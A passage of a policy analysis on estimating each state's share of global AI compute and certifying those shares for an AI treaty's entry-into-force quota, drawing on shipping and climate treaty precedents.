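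Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* adds company disclosures and analysts' estimates to work out who owns the chips. It estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Chinese companies owned just over 5%. Much of the remaining 24% or so is in a category called "Other", for which Epoch AI has no full breakdown. If these figures are right, the American share by ownership is between 71% and about 95%. Epoch AI assigns ownership "informally without strict legal/financial criteria", which would be a weak basis for a treaty.

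### Estimates from customs records

Sales figures do not show which country a chip ends up in, so Epoch AI based its 72% and 10% estimates on customs records and added the chips that China makes itself. The estimates cover deliveries from 2022 to June 2026. Shipments are easier to follow because companies package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan, according to 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*.

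The American share of new compute is rising. It was 60% to 63% in each year from 2022 to 2024, 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026, according to Epoch figures reported in Banyan Hill's investment newsletter *Chart of the Week*.

These figures allow a rough estimate of the American share at earlier dates. The American share in mid-2026 was 72% of 31 million H100-equivalents, or 22.3 million. Subtracting 78% of the 11 million sold in the first half of 2026 leaves 13.7 million, or 69% of the total at the end of 2025. Subtracting 72% of the 8 million sold in the second half of 2025 leaves 8.0 million, or between 66% and 67% of the total in mid-2025. By this estimate, the share rose by five or six percentage points in a year.

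US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that the United States will have 80% of global computing power by 2028, according to IANS's *US to have 80 per cent of global computing power by 2028* (2026). A country's share of total compute cannot exceed its highest yearly share of new compute, so the United States would have to take more than 80% of new compute for a while.

Customs records have their own errors. The product codes also cover ordinary processors and computers, as the trade-data site World Trade Atlas notes, so analysts have to estimate which shipments contain AI chips. Some traders also declare goods falsely. In October 2026, Malaysian officers intercepted 30 servers with advanced AI chips declared as electric components, according to the Associated Press' *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (2026).

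Two countries' records of the same trade can also differ. Juniewicz found in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At about $35,000 per chip, which is what Colossus's hardware cost, the $3.2 billion gap would be about 90,000 chips. If each equalled an H100, they would make up roughly 0.5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

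### Estimates from lists of data centres

An older method lists data centres one by one, mainly from public announcements and news reports. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* compiled 500 systems this way, covering perhaps 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer performance in March 2025. The United States had about 75% of the performance in the dataset and China about 15%. A larger version of the dataset lists 786 clusters. Visuals for Humans' *Compute Power by Geography* used the 482 with a known location and speed, and found shares of 77.6% for the United States and 10.8% for China.

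The headline figure for China's share has fallen from 15% to 10% since March 2025, but much of that drop could come from the change of method. The list put the United States' share at 75%, while the customs figures imply about 66%. It left only 10% for all other countries, against 18% in the customs data, which suggests that it misses many sites in smaller countries. It probably misses Chinese sites too. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat its Chinese figures as lower bounds because coverage is limited and China's computing infrastructure is opaque.

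The clearer change since then is the growth in total compute. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. That is a tenth of all the computing power that chip companies had sold by the end of 2025.

If a company does not publish a chip count, analysts can estimate a site's power supply from company disclosures or satellite images and convert that to chips, but the conversion is imprecise. According to The Decoder, Epoch's estimate of 15 million H100-equivalents corresponded to a power demand of just over 10 gigawatts, or about 0.7 kilowatts each. Colossus drew 1.5 kilowatts per chip. A 300-megawatt site would have about 430,000 H100-equivalents at the first rate and 200,000 at the second.

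Lists can also include unbuilt data centres. A chart on the data-graphics site Voronoi gives the United States 39.6 million H100-equivalents, the United Arab Emirates 23 million, Saudi Arabia 7 million and China 400,000. The Emirati figure exceeds all the AI compute sold by the end of 2025. The chart gives the Emirates only 188,000 chips, so each would have to equal more than 120 H100s. The most likely explanation is that the compute figures include planned sites. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) avoids this problem by listing Nvidia chips separately as deployed, installing or announced. It also avoids counting the same chips for both a data centre's operator and its tenant.

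### The estimates side by side

| Source | Date | United States | China | What it counts | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, imports | 2022 to June 2026 | 72% | About 10% | Compute delivered, by location | World, from customs and Chinese production data |
| Banyan Hill, from the same data | First half of 2026 | 78% | – | New compute only, by location | Same |
| 何, from the same data | 2022 to June 2026 | – | 18% | Number of chips, by location | Same |
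| Epoch AI, owners | End of 2025 | At least 71% | Just over 5% | H100-equivalents, by owner | Chips from five designers, without smuggled chips in China |
| Visuals for Humans | 2025 | 77.6% | 10.8% | 16-bit speed, by location | 482 clusters |
| *Trends in AI Supercomputers* | March 2025 | 75% | 15% | 16-bit speed, by location | 10% to 20% of world performance |

China's share ranges from just over 5% to 18%. It is highest when every chip counts equally, because the average chip in China has about half the computing power of the average chip elsewhere.

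China's share would be lower if compute were measured with Epoch's index of how many requests a chip can serve at once when running AI agents. The index accounts for memory and the connections between chips as well as speed. Nvidia's Blackwell chips had 50% of the world's peak speed in mid-2026 but 73% of its capacity on this index, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*. If China had 10% of peak speed and no Blackwell chips, it would have a fifth of the non-Blackwell compute. A fifth of the remaining 27% is about 5% of the world's capacity on the index. The index is uncertain, since in one test a Blackwell chip achieved only about half the predicted output.

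### Smuggled, domestic, secret and idle chips

Smuggling is the largest known source of error in estimates of China's compute. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, or 1.5% to 8% of the world total. Its median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's compute. Sales figures already include these chips, so finding them in China would raise its share and lower another state's without changing the world total.

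In one case that came to light in November 2026, Gigabyte, a Taiwanese server maker, traced a rack of 72 restricted Nvidia chips in a Shanghai data centre to a legal sale in Malaysia, according to The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026). Malaysia may be unable to correct such errors itself. Its trade minister said his officials lacked proper records of who buys the chips, according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026).

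Chinese-made chips matter less for now. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Even if Huawei made twice that much, China's share of the year's new compute would rise by less than four percentage points. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest data centre in the world.

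An undisclosed government cluster would be missing from a list of data centres, but its chips would usually still be in the supplier's sales figures. In China, some of those chips might come from designers that Epoch does not track. Government and commercial compute are also hard to separate there, because China is building a National Integrated Computing Network to pool public and private data centres, according to RAND's *Full Stack* (2025). However, a hidden cluster would have to be very large to matter, since one with 100,000 H100-equivalents would be only 0.5% of the total at the end of 2025.

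Each state's share also depends on whether the count includes chips that companies have bought but not yet switched on. If installation takes two quarters, as Epoch AI assumes, the chips running at the end of 2025 were those sold by mid-2025. The United States had between 66% and 67% of these, provided that the lag was the same everywhere, and 69% of all chips sold. It might therefore have met a 67% quota alone if all sold chips counted, but just missed it if only running chips did.

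### Two estimates of China's compute

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* tries to count every chip that China has obtained by any route. Its total of about 2.7 million H100-equivalents includes an estimate of what Chinese companies rent from Western clouds. The next day, ChinaTalk published a colleague's estimate of 2.8 million, based on how much computation China's AI services need. The two authors did not share their numbers until both had finished.

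The second estimate starts from 237,000 H100-equivalents running continuously to answer users. If deployed chips work at 55% of capacity, China needs about 431,000 for this. Adding 128,000 for training gives a minimum of roughly 558,000. The author then assumes that only 20% of all China's chips are operating at any given moment, and

$$\frac{558{,}000}{0.20} \approx 2.8 \text{ million}$$

The author considers anything from 10% to 30% plausible for that last figure. At 10%, the total would be 5.6 million, and at 30% it would be 1.9 million. The author acknowledges that the match between the two estimates is therefore only weak support for either. The 2.8 million would be 14% of the 20 million worldwide, but some of the compute in that 2.8 million is in other countries.

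### Error ranges

The ranges below cover the more credible sources and the known gaps. They are judgements, not statistical confidence intervals.

| State | By location | By ownership |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 65% to 80% | 71% to 95% |
| China | 6% to 15% | 5% to 13% |
| Any other single state | Less than 1% to about 6% | No useful estimate |

China's lower bound by location is roughly the 5% held by its companies plus the low estimate for smuggled chips. Its upper bound by location comes from the 2025 list of data centres. The 13% in the other column includes the high estimate for smuggled chips.

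The data for other states are much poorer. The Ghana Report's *Forget GDP. Meet GDI* places the EU, Norway and Japan after China in Epoch's 2025 ranking but gives no percentages for them. The Indian news site ABP Live puts India at 1.6%. India's share in the Voronoi data is similar, at 1.2 million of the ten leading countries' 79 million H100-equivalents, so ABP Live's figure may also include planned sites. If India really had 1.2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, its share of the world total was 6%. The 188,000 chips listed for the Emirates would be about 1% of the world total if each equalled an H100, and 2% if they were as fast as Google's TPUv7.

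All states other than the United States and China together hold about 18% of AI compute. A third of that, 6%, seems a generous upper limit for any one of them, though the EU as a bloc could hold more.

### Frontier developers by home state

The number of developers counted depends almost entirely on the criterion. Epoch AI tracks the compute of five of the world's top frontier developers: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI. Elsewhere, it refers to China's "six leading AI firms".

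| Criterion | United States | China | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| The five developers, by ultimate parent's headquarters | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| The five developers, by their own headquarters | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| The five developers and the six Chinese firms, by ultimate parent's headquarters | 5 | 6 | 0 |

The United States could meet any quota alone under the first count. Under the last, it has 45% and China just under 55%, so even a 55% quota would require both countries. But the six Chinese firms come from a study of revenue, and together they earn only about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic. The first count better shows who trains with the most compute, although it leaves out Chinese developers that the drafters of a safety treaty would probably want to cover.

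Training compute gives a result between these two. Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* attributes nearly all the estimated training compute of the frontier models in Epoch's database to the United States and China, dividing multinational models among the countries involved.

### Could these data settle a quota?

The table below applies the ranges by location to four groups of ratifying states.

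| Who has ratified | Combined share | 55% met? | 67% met? | 90% met? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The United States and states with almost no compute | 65% to 80% | Yes | Unclear | No |
| The United States and China only | 71% to 95% | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| Everyone except China | 85% to 94% | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| Everyone except the United States | 20% to 35% | No | No | No |

In all four cases, public data could show whether a 55% quota had been met. It would be unclear whether a 67% quota had been met if the United States had joined without other large holders, and whether a 90% quota had been met if either China or most of the smaller holders had stayed out.

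Counting by ownership would change some of these answers. The 71% owned by the five American companies would probably meet a 67% quota, even if no other state with much compute had ratified. But the same group might also reach 90%, depending on who owns the chips in the "Other" category.

Under a 67% quota with compute counted by location, the United States would need partners with at least two percentage points of the world's compute to meet the quota beyond reasonable doubt. China could easily supply that. India or the United Arab Emirates might each have enough, but estimates of their compute are too uncertain to be sure.

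## Who could certify the shares?

No existing body could certify each state's share of the world's AI compute. The most workable substitute is probably a table that technical experts prepare from national declarations and chip makers' sales records, and governments approve when they adopt the treaty. Shipping treaties have faced similar problems, and one requires states to submit their data before they can ratify.

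### Cargo figures as the price of ratifying

The 2010 Protocol on hazardous and noxious substances (HNS) sets up compensation for accidents at sea involving chemicals, liquefied gas and other dangerous cargo. Its depositary is the Secretary-General of the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping. The shipowner pays first, up to a limit, and then a fund financed by the companies that receive such cargo pays more, according to IMO (2026).

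The protocol enters into force eighteen months after states meet two conditions. At least twelve must ratify, including four whose ships total at least 2 million units of gross tonnage (a measure of ship size) per state. Companies in the ratifying states must also have received at least 40 million tonnes of relevant cargo in the previous calendar year. Oil and liquefied gas do not count towards the 40 million, because the fund has separate accounts for them.

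The HNS Convention's *2010 HNS Protocol* requires a state to submit its cargo figures for the previous year when it ratifies, and the Secretary-General must refuse a ratification that arrives without them. The state then reports by 31 May every year until the protocol enters into force. If it misses a report, it stops counting as a contracting state until it submits it. The Secretary-General circulates the figures, so other governments can check them for mistakes.

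The protocol lapses if fewer than six parties remain, or a year after the annual data show that their total cargo fell below 30 million tonnes. The parties can extend it temporarily if the total is still above 25 million tonnes and the drop looks exceptional.

The total was far too small at first. Five states reported 15.3 million tonnes for 2019, according to IMO's *2019 data on contributing cargo pursuant to article 28(2)(a)(ii)* (2021). The total fell to 14.7 million tonnes for 2020, although a sixth state had joined, according to IMO's *2020 data on contributing cargo pursuant to article 28(2)(a)(ii)* (2022).

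Belgium, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden ratified together in April 2026, bringing the number of states to twelve and adding almost 28 million tonnes, according to IMO's *Ratifications to 2010 HNS Convention* (2026). The other eight states had received more than 22 million tonnes in 2024, but IMO had to wait for their 2025 figures. By 29 May it had all the reports, and the total was 49,484,117 tonnes, according to IMO's *Fulfilment of requirements for the entry into force* (2026). The protocol will enter into force on 29 November 2027, more than seventeen years after its adoption. On 30 June 2026 Finland became the thirteenth state to ratify, according to the treaty's website, HNS Convention (2026).

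The drafters had left several definitions to the fund's assembly, which cannot meet until the protocol is in force. But states needed those definitions to produce the figures that would bring it into force. IMO's *Guidelines on reporting of HNS contributing cargo* (2013) supplied non-binding interim rules. Companies report their own cargo, a national authority checks the reports, and an official signs a form confirming that the national figures are complete and correct. Before entry into force, the state gives IMO only its totals, not company names or amounts.

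Exaggeration can cost money under this system, because companies pay the fund in proportion to their cargo. The quota is also a volume rather than a share of a world total, so nobody has to estimate how much cargo the other states receive.

An AI treaty could copy this by requiring ratifying states to hold, for example, 14 million H100-equivalents instead of 70% of the world's compute. But global compute is growing too fast for a fixed amount to work for long. The United States alone probably had about 22 million H100-equivalents by mid-2026.

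### Ship tonnage from a commercial register

Other shipping treaties do set their thresholds as a share of a world total. The Ballast Water Management Convention, on the water ships carry for stability, needed ratification by 30 states with a combined 35% of the world's merchant tonnage. IMO takes its tonnage figures from a data company, IHS Maritime & Trade, and for treaty purposes normally uses those for 31 December.

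This arrangement ran into trouble in November 2015, when Morocco, Indonesia and Ghana ratified. According to IMO's *Entry into force still unconfirmed* (2015), the total might have just passed 35%, based on figures IMO had compiled to set its members' financial contributions. Some of those figures were unverified, and several fleets had changed size since June. The Secretary-General therefore asked for a complete check of the data.

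In January 2016, IMO's *Insufficient tonnage to trigger entry into force despite recent ratifications* (2016) put the tonnage share at 34.56% at most. The final figure was 34.35%, according to ECO Magazine's *IMO* (2016).

For weeks nobody knew whether the treaty's twelve-month waiting period had begun, even though ships have flags, registration numbers and measured tonnages. Chips have no comparable register. The HNS and Montreal totals were both well above their quotas, but a treaty cannot count on such a margin.

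### A procedure for compute

A certifier could combine the methods of these treaties with checks on the chips themselves. The table is for a treaty that counts chips by territory.

| Step | What it detects | What it misses | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration of sites and chips | Little by itself, but it gives others a figure to check | Whatever the government hides or does not know about | Locations, including military ones |
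| Comparison with makers' sales records | Chips bought but not declared, or declared but never bought | Smuggled chips and many resales | Customers and prices |
| Power use and satellite images | Large undeclared sites, and sites with too little power for their declared chips | Small sites and idle chips | When a site is busy |
| Inspection | Missing, fake or broken chips | Sites that nobody has found | Hardware layout and perhaps details of the models |
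| Publication of a table | Errors that outside experts can spot | Errors in figures that only one state can check | National capacity, and a company's if it owns most of the chips |
| Objection | Errors that rival governments know about | Errors that suit everyone | The objector's intelligence sources |
| Final certification | Mistakes in the addition | Anything the earlier steps missed | Nothing new |

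### Declarations, sales records and registries

The operator of each data centre should probably make the report, regardless of who owns or rents the chips. The HNS guidelines make the company that physically receives the cargo responsible for reporting it. The treaty also lets that company name a client as the real receiver, but the HNS Convention's *Questionnaires on HNS Reporting* (2023) warns that this could lead to "uncertainty and possibly unfair application".

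A declaration should list chips, not every data centre. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that some data centres run classified government networks, and that more than 80% of data-centre power is used for work other than AI. A state could report its classified AI sites as a single total, although the sites would then be harder to check.

Suppose a state declares 500,000 H100-equivalents, but chipmakers recorded shipping 560,000 there. If the state can show that companies re-exported 30,000 and scrapped 10,000, the unexplained gap is 20,000, or 0.1% of a world total of 20 million. A gap that small matters only if the treaty is very close to its quota.

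Sales records get less reliable as chips change hands. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describe a few large distributors that supply a scattered global network of small resellers. Documents can also be forged. Avellar and Grunewald rate document checks as relatively well established but low in effectiveness. Chipmakers could protect commercial secrets by showing their records to an auditor who passes on only national totals.

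A chip registry would leave less to reconstruct. Each chip would get a unique identifier, and the registry would track it from the factory to the data centre to destruction, much as nuclear inspectors account for uranium. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates registries as feasible in the near term and says that analysts can already use trade data. Fewer than two dozen plants made advanced chips in 2023, so tracking would start at only a few sites. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, seven of which include a registry of chip locations.

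A registry would not automatically include chips sold before it began, but this gap would shrink quickly. If the world's stock kept growing 2.6-fold a year, older chips would make up about 38% of it after one year and 15% after two. Starting a registry when negotiations begin could therefore make certification much easier by the time they end.

### Power readings and satellite images

Data on a site's electricity supply are most useful for catching exaggerated declarations of compute. Suppose a state declares 100,000 H100-equivalents at a site with a 60-megawatt supply. Even at 0.7 kilowatts each, the average implied by Epoch AI's world total, the site could run only about 86,000.

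Power readings are weaker evidence of what a dishonest operator is hiding. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) calls it an open question how well they can bound the amount of secret computation, and derives an upper bound from a site's readings. A certifier would have a further problem, because it must also count idle chips, which draw little power.

Satellites can find large data centres by their cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this method reliable above 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100-equivalents, but say it might fail below that. They also report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners, while the large sites it has identified house only 15% of them. This is an obstacle for a treaty that counts chips by territory, because a certifier can know that Microsoft owns a chip without knowing which country it is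 in.

Small hidden sites matter less for certifying shares than for enforcing a ban. If the total is 20 million H100-equivalents, one site just below the 10-megawatt limit would change a state's share by 0.05 percentage points. To hide a full percentage point, the state would need to conceal 200,000 H100-equivalents, which would take at least twenty such sites.

### Inspections and location checks

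Inspectors can compare serial numbers with the declaration and test whether the machines work. They do not need to check every chip. If 5% of a site's declared chips were fake, a random sample of 60 would include at least one fake with probability

$$1 - 0.95^{60} \approx 0.95$$

The sample has to be random, and the inspectors have to be able to recognise fakes. Avellar and Grunewald rate on-site inspection as highly effective, but they also describe a 2026 US indictment of three men linked to the server maker Super Micro. Prosecutors allege that the men shipped servers to China and showed inspectors non-working replicas with copied labels and serial numbers. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm.

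Inspections are also the most intrusive step. To protect trade secrets, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) recommends limiting them to the largest clusters and perhaps to randomly chosen chips or racks. For new sites, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests copying the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks a facility's design during construction to make sure it has no hidden rooms.

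A certifier could check roughly where some chips are without visiting them. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes how a server in a known place would send the chip a challenge and time the reply. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a 10-millisecond round trip means the chip is within about 1,000 kilometres of the server. Using several servers can narrow the area. The owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but not closer, because the owner cannot make the signal travel faster.

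This method could distinguish a chip in Texas from one in Shanghai, but probably not a chip in Singapore from one just across the strait in Malaysia. Avellar and Grunewald rate it as highly effective and not invasive, and think regulators could introduce it in about a year. Their rating is a forecast, because nobody yet uses the method to verify export controls. It relies on the chip proving its identity, and it gives little information while chips are in transit or in a warehouse.

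### The table, objections and the certificate

The certifier would then publish one total per state, with an uncertainty range. Every negotiating state should be able to object, including those that have not ratified, because their compute is part of the world total. An objector might know about a hidden site from a spy satellite or an informant and be unwilling to reveal its source. Letting it show the evidence to the certifier in private would help, but the accused state would then have trouble answering evidence it had not seen.

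The certifier also needs a rule for totals close to the quota. One cautious option would use the lowest credible figure for the states that have ratified and the highest for the rest. If *L* is the ratifying states' combined low estimate and *U* is the other states' combined high estimate, the certifier would confirm the quota only when

$$\frac{L}{L + U} \ge q$$

Suppose the world has 21 million H100-equivalents and ratifying states hold between 14 and 16 million of them. The middle estimate puts their share at 71%. The cautious rule counts only 14 million, or 66.7%, so it would not confirm a quota of 67%. This makes the treaty unlikely to take effect before the quota is met, but it also lets bad data delay the treaty, which gives opponents a reason to keep their figures vague.

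The certifier's ruling should stand unless someone proves fraud. Otherwise each corrected sales figure could reopen the question of whether the treaty is in force.

### Certifying before there are inspectors

Koopmanschap and Barten argue that a treaty that tracks all new chips needs to search for hidden ones only when states join. Certification has to happen even earlier, before any state has accepted inspections. HNS shows that a treaty can demand data from states that want to ratify, but it can't demand data from the others. There are four main ways to deal with this problem.

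Negotiators could agree on a table of shares when they adopt the treaty, like those annexed to the copper and jute agreements. Governments would bargain over the figures, and a large state might refuse to sign unless it got the weight it wanted. But they would argue only once, before anyone knew which ratification would be decisive.

A preparatory commission could instead collect data between adoption and entry into force. It could hire technical staff and arrange voluntary visits, but could not compel states to admit its staff. The test-ban treaty has had such a commission since 1996 and is still not in force. An existing secretariat could also do this work. For example, the IOPC Funds, which compensate victims of oil spills, have been preparing the new hazardous and noxious substances (HNS) fund since 2010. A commission seems worth setting up mainly if the treaty will need inspectors and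 new figures later anyway.

An independent panel would be quicker and could estimate the compute of states that report nothing. Its role would resemble that of IHS in shipping. The United States and China would both have to trust the panel, so each could nominate half the members, and the two could agree on a chair. The panel would also need trained auditors, and Avellar and Grunewald note that there is no accreditation system for chip-export auditors yet.

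The easiest method is to accept declarations unless someone challenges them, much as UNEP did with its own estimates before the Montreal Protocol took effect. This works if somebody knows enough to object and has a reason to. States eager for the treaty to take effect may overlook each other's exaggerations, while opponents may challenge every figure to delay it. Setting a short deadline for challenges and requiring evidence would limit such delays.

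The best choice is probably a combination in which a panel drafts the table during the negotiations, using declarations where it has them and estimates where it does not. Silence by the deadline would count as acceptance, and the conference would adopt the table together with the treaty. Governments might still reject the panel's estimates, but no state could stop the work by refusing to report.

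### Reasons to overstate or understate

A state that has not ratified can exaggerate its compute to keep the treaty from taking effect. If ratifying states hold 18.2 million of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents, they have 91% and meet a 90% quota. If an outsider falsely claimed another 300,000, their share would fall to 89.7%. The certifier should never accept a higher figure from an outsider without sales records or other evidence.

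Charging members by compute, as HNS does by cargo, would do little to discourage states from exaggerating their compute. If members shared a budget of $500 million a year, a state that raised its weight from 10% to 15% would pay only $25 million more a year, which is little for the added influence over whether a major treaty takes effect.

Using the same figures later for inspections would be more effective. A state that had declared chips it did not have could not show them to inspectors and might be suspected of diverting them. A state that had hidden chips would risk inspectors finding them and treating them as a violation. Neither risk would deter a state that never plans to ratify.

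A country may care more about secrecy than influence. If China declared its smuggled chips, it would confirm breaches of American export law and might help investigators find the suppliers. Giving only a national total, as HNS allows before entry into force, would reduce this risk. The United States might also want to hide military clusters.

The American government can also check other states' declarations more easily than they can check its own, because American companies hold most of the sales records that a certifier would use. Unless a panel could see those records directly, along with those of the Taiwanese plants that package the chips, China would have good reason to doubt the table.

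### Could anyone verify China's figures?

David Sacks, a top AI adviser to President Trump, argued that the United States could not verify whether China kept any commitment on AI. Contrasting this with nuclear tensions with the Soviet Union, he told Fox News, "we don't have trust and we can't verify", according to the Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026).

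Researchers who have designed such systems disagree, though with reservations. Scher and colleagues start from the same lack of trust. Their draft supports separate American and Chinese efforts to check compliance, using intelligence agencies, supply-chain records, power monitoring, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. They accept that verification might leak sensitive information and could become unworkable if developers change how they build AI.

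Koopmanschap and Barten support part of Sacks's case. They expect that inspectors could control chips at known sites and track new ones, but that finding hidden chips would become unmanageable as dangerous projects came to need fewer chips. They also set aside legal and sovereignty problems, which may be the hardest part in China.

The Cold War comparison supports Sacks less than it seems to. Soviet objections to on-site inspections held up arms control, and the agreements of the early 1970s relied on satellites, overflights, seismographs and intelligence, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. Governments made those agreements without the inspections that Sacks might consider essential today. Very large data centres are at least as easy to see as missile silos, although chips are harder to see.

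Sacks was also talking about whether China would keep its promises, which is harder to check than its share of compute. One hidden cluster could break a training ban while hardly changing China's weight. If the United States and China both ratified, a dispute over China's figures could matter under a 90% quota but not under a 67% one.

His objection could still stop the United States from ratifying, however good the table was. China has doubts too. The Associated Press reported that a social media account linked to Chinese state media wrote that substantive talks could begin only after the United States showed that safety rules worked on its own companies. If neither government wants to disclose its compute first, they could give the panel sealed declarations on the same day.

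## Should the shares be frozen or updated?

An AI treaty should probably fix each state's share of compute on one recent date, keep those figures for a year or two, and replace them if the treaty has not met its quota by then. Permanently frozen figures could become badly outdated, because treaties with weighted thresholds have taken from eleven months to sixteen years to enter into force. Constantly updated figures would change the ratifying states' combined share while governments were still trying to reach the quota. This happened to a shipping treaty in 2016, when it was within one percentage point of its quota for months.

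### Paris: one table, figures from different years

To take effect, the Paris Agreement on climate change needed ratification by at least 55 parties that together accounted for at least 55% of world greenhouse gas emissions. Article 21 froze the shares on 12 December 2015, the day governments adopted the agreement, using the latest figures each party had reported by then. The Kyoto and Montreal protocols had each used figures from a single past year, 1990 for Kyoto and 1986 for Montreal.

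The emissions figures used for the Paris Agreement varied widely in age. UNFCCC's *Information provided in accordance with paragraph 104 of decision 1/CP.21* lists American and Russian emissions for 2013, Chinese emissions for 2005 and Indian emissions for 2000. Three countries' figures dated from 1990, and five had none. In a note under the table, UNFCCC warns that the total is not an accurate estimate of world emissions.

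The table gave China 20.09% and the United States 17.89%. If China's emissions grew by half between 2005 and 2013, using 2013 figures for China would have raised its share to 27% and cut the American share to 16%. The agreement entered into force on 4 November 2016, less than eleven months after adoption, so the age of the data probably mattered more than any change in that time.

The same rule would work much worse for compute. Suppose two states have equal compute, but one reports this year's figure and the other last year's. If both states' compute grew at the recent world rate of 2.6-fold a year, the state with the older figure would get 28% of their combined weight instead of half. A compute table therefore needs figures for the same date from every state, even if some are estimates.

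### Ballast water: current tonnage

To enter into force, the Ballast Water Management Convention needed ratification by 30 states with 35% of the world's merchant tonnage, and IMO recalculated their share as fleets changed. The convention dates from February 2004, according to Winston & Strawn's *International Ballast Water Convention to Enter into Force on September 8, 2017* (2016). It met the requirement for states long before the one for tonnage. The table covers the last year in which its tonnage share was below 35%.

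| Date | What happened | States | Share of world tonnage |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2015 | Before the November ratifications | 44 | 32.89% |
| December 2015 | Unverified figures after Morocco, Indonesia and Ghana ratified | 47 | Possibly just over 35% |
| January 2016 | Partial check of the data | 47 | At most 34.56% |
| February 2016 | Full check | 47 | 34.35% |
| March 2016 | Belgium and Fiji joined | 49 | 34.82% |
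| June 2016 | Just before Peru joined | 50 | 34.81% |
| June 2016 | Peru joined | 51 | 34.87% |
| September 2016 | Finland joined | 52 | 35.14% |

In December 2015, industry sources thought the total might be only 0.02 or 0.03 percentage points from the quota (Seatrade Maritime, 2015). After the full check, it was 0.65 points short, according to Navigator Magazine's *Verification of tonnage figures for BWM Convention completed* (2016). If the November ratifications had been enough, the convention would have entered into force on 24 November 2016 (IMO, 2015) instead of 8 September 2017. Shipowners, who had to install treatment equipment, could not be sure of the date until Finland ratified.

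The total tonnage share could also fall while the number of states rose. IMO's *Whats New 2016* (2016) gives 34.82% for 49 states in March. By June another state had joined, but the total was 34.81% before Peru acceded, according to CNSS's *BWM Convention still 0.13% short in tonnage terms as Peru accedes* (2016). Peru then added 0.06 percentage points.

Chambers, in *Finnish ballast water convention approval to trigger global ratification*, reported that Finland's accession would add 0.14% of the world fleet and bring the total to 35.01%, but the actual total was 35.1441%, according to IMO (2016). No other state had joined since Peru, so the extra 0.13 points must have come from changes in the tonnage figures.

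If Finland's share was still 0.14%, the other 51 states together had almost exactly 35%. Changes in their fleets may therefore have brought the convention to its quota before Finland joined, although IMO treated Finland's accession as the trigger. A clause with updated weights would have to specify whether updated figures can meet the quota without a new ratification.

By June 2017 the convention had 59 parties with 65.18% of world tonnage, according to IMO (2017). The Bahamas and Singapore were among those that joined late. The dispute over fractions of a percentage point had affected when the convention took effect, but it gave little indication of how much of the world fleet the convention would eventually cover.

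### Ship recycling: a condition that grew with the fleet

The Hong Kong Convention of 2009, on breaking up old ships safely, added a condition about recycling capacity. IMO's *Calculation of recycling capacity for meeting the entry into force conditions* (2014) sets out the full rule. At least 15 states had to join, with at least 40% of the world's merchant tonnage, and their combined recycling capacity had to be at least 3% of their fleets' tonnage. The convention would enter into force 24 months after states met all three conditions.

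To measure capacity, the IMO took the largest annual tonnage each state had recycled in the preceding ten years. A state that recycled 2 million tons in its best year and 500,000 in its most recent would be credited with a capacity of 2 million tons.

The required capacity rose with the world fleet. Ratifying states with exactly 40% of world tonnage would have needed 12.5 million tons of recycling capacity on 2011 figures and 17.2 million on 2020 figures, according to IMO's *Calculation of recycling capacity for meeting the entry-into-force conditions* (2021). In 2014 India and Turkey together had enough capacity to meet the requirement of 13.5 million tons. By September 2021 both had joined, but the 17 parties' combined capacity of 13.95 million tons was no longer enough for 40% of the fleet.

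The recycling condition could also become harder to meet when a state joined. The 17 parties had 29.77% of world tonnage in 2021, and their recycling capacity was about 3.3% of their own fleets. If a state with many ships and no recycling industry had brought them up to the required 40%, their capacity would have fallen to 2.4% of the larger fleet, too little to meet the recycling condition.

This gave states with large fleets a reason to wait. Hiremath (2020) reports in *5 things to know about Hong Kong Convention* that Liberia and the Marshall Islands, either of which could have met the tonnage condition, appeared to favour the convention but were reluctant to ratify because their ships might make the recycling condition too hard to meet. The Maritime Executive calls this effect on large flag states unintended.

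The ten-year rule also counted capacity that no longer existed in practice. According to Hiremath, China had banned imports of ships for recycling, but its 2012 total of 8.2 million tons would still count until May 2023. *Hong Kong Convention Enters Into Force* (Schuler, 2025) reports that states met all the conditions in June 2023 and that the convention entered into force on 26 June 2025.

### How quickly compute shares could drift

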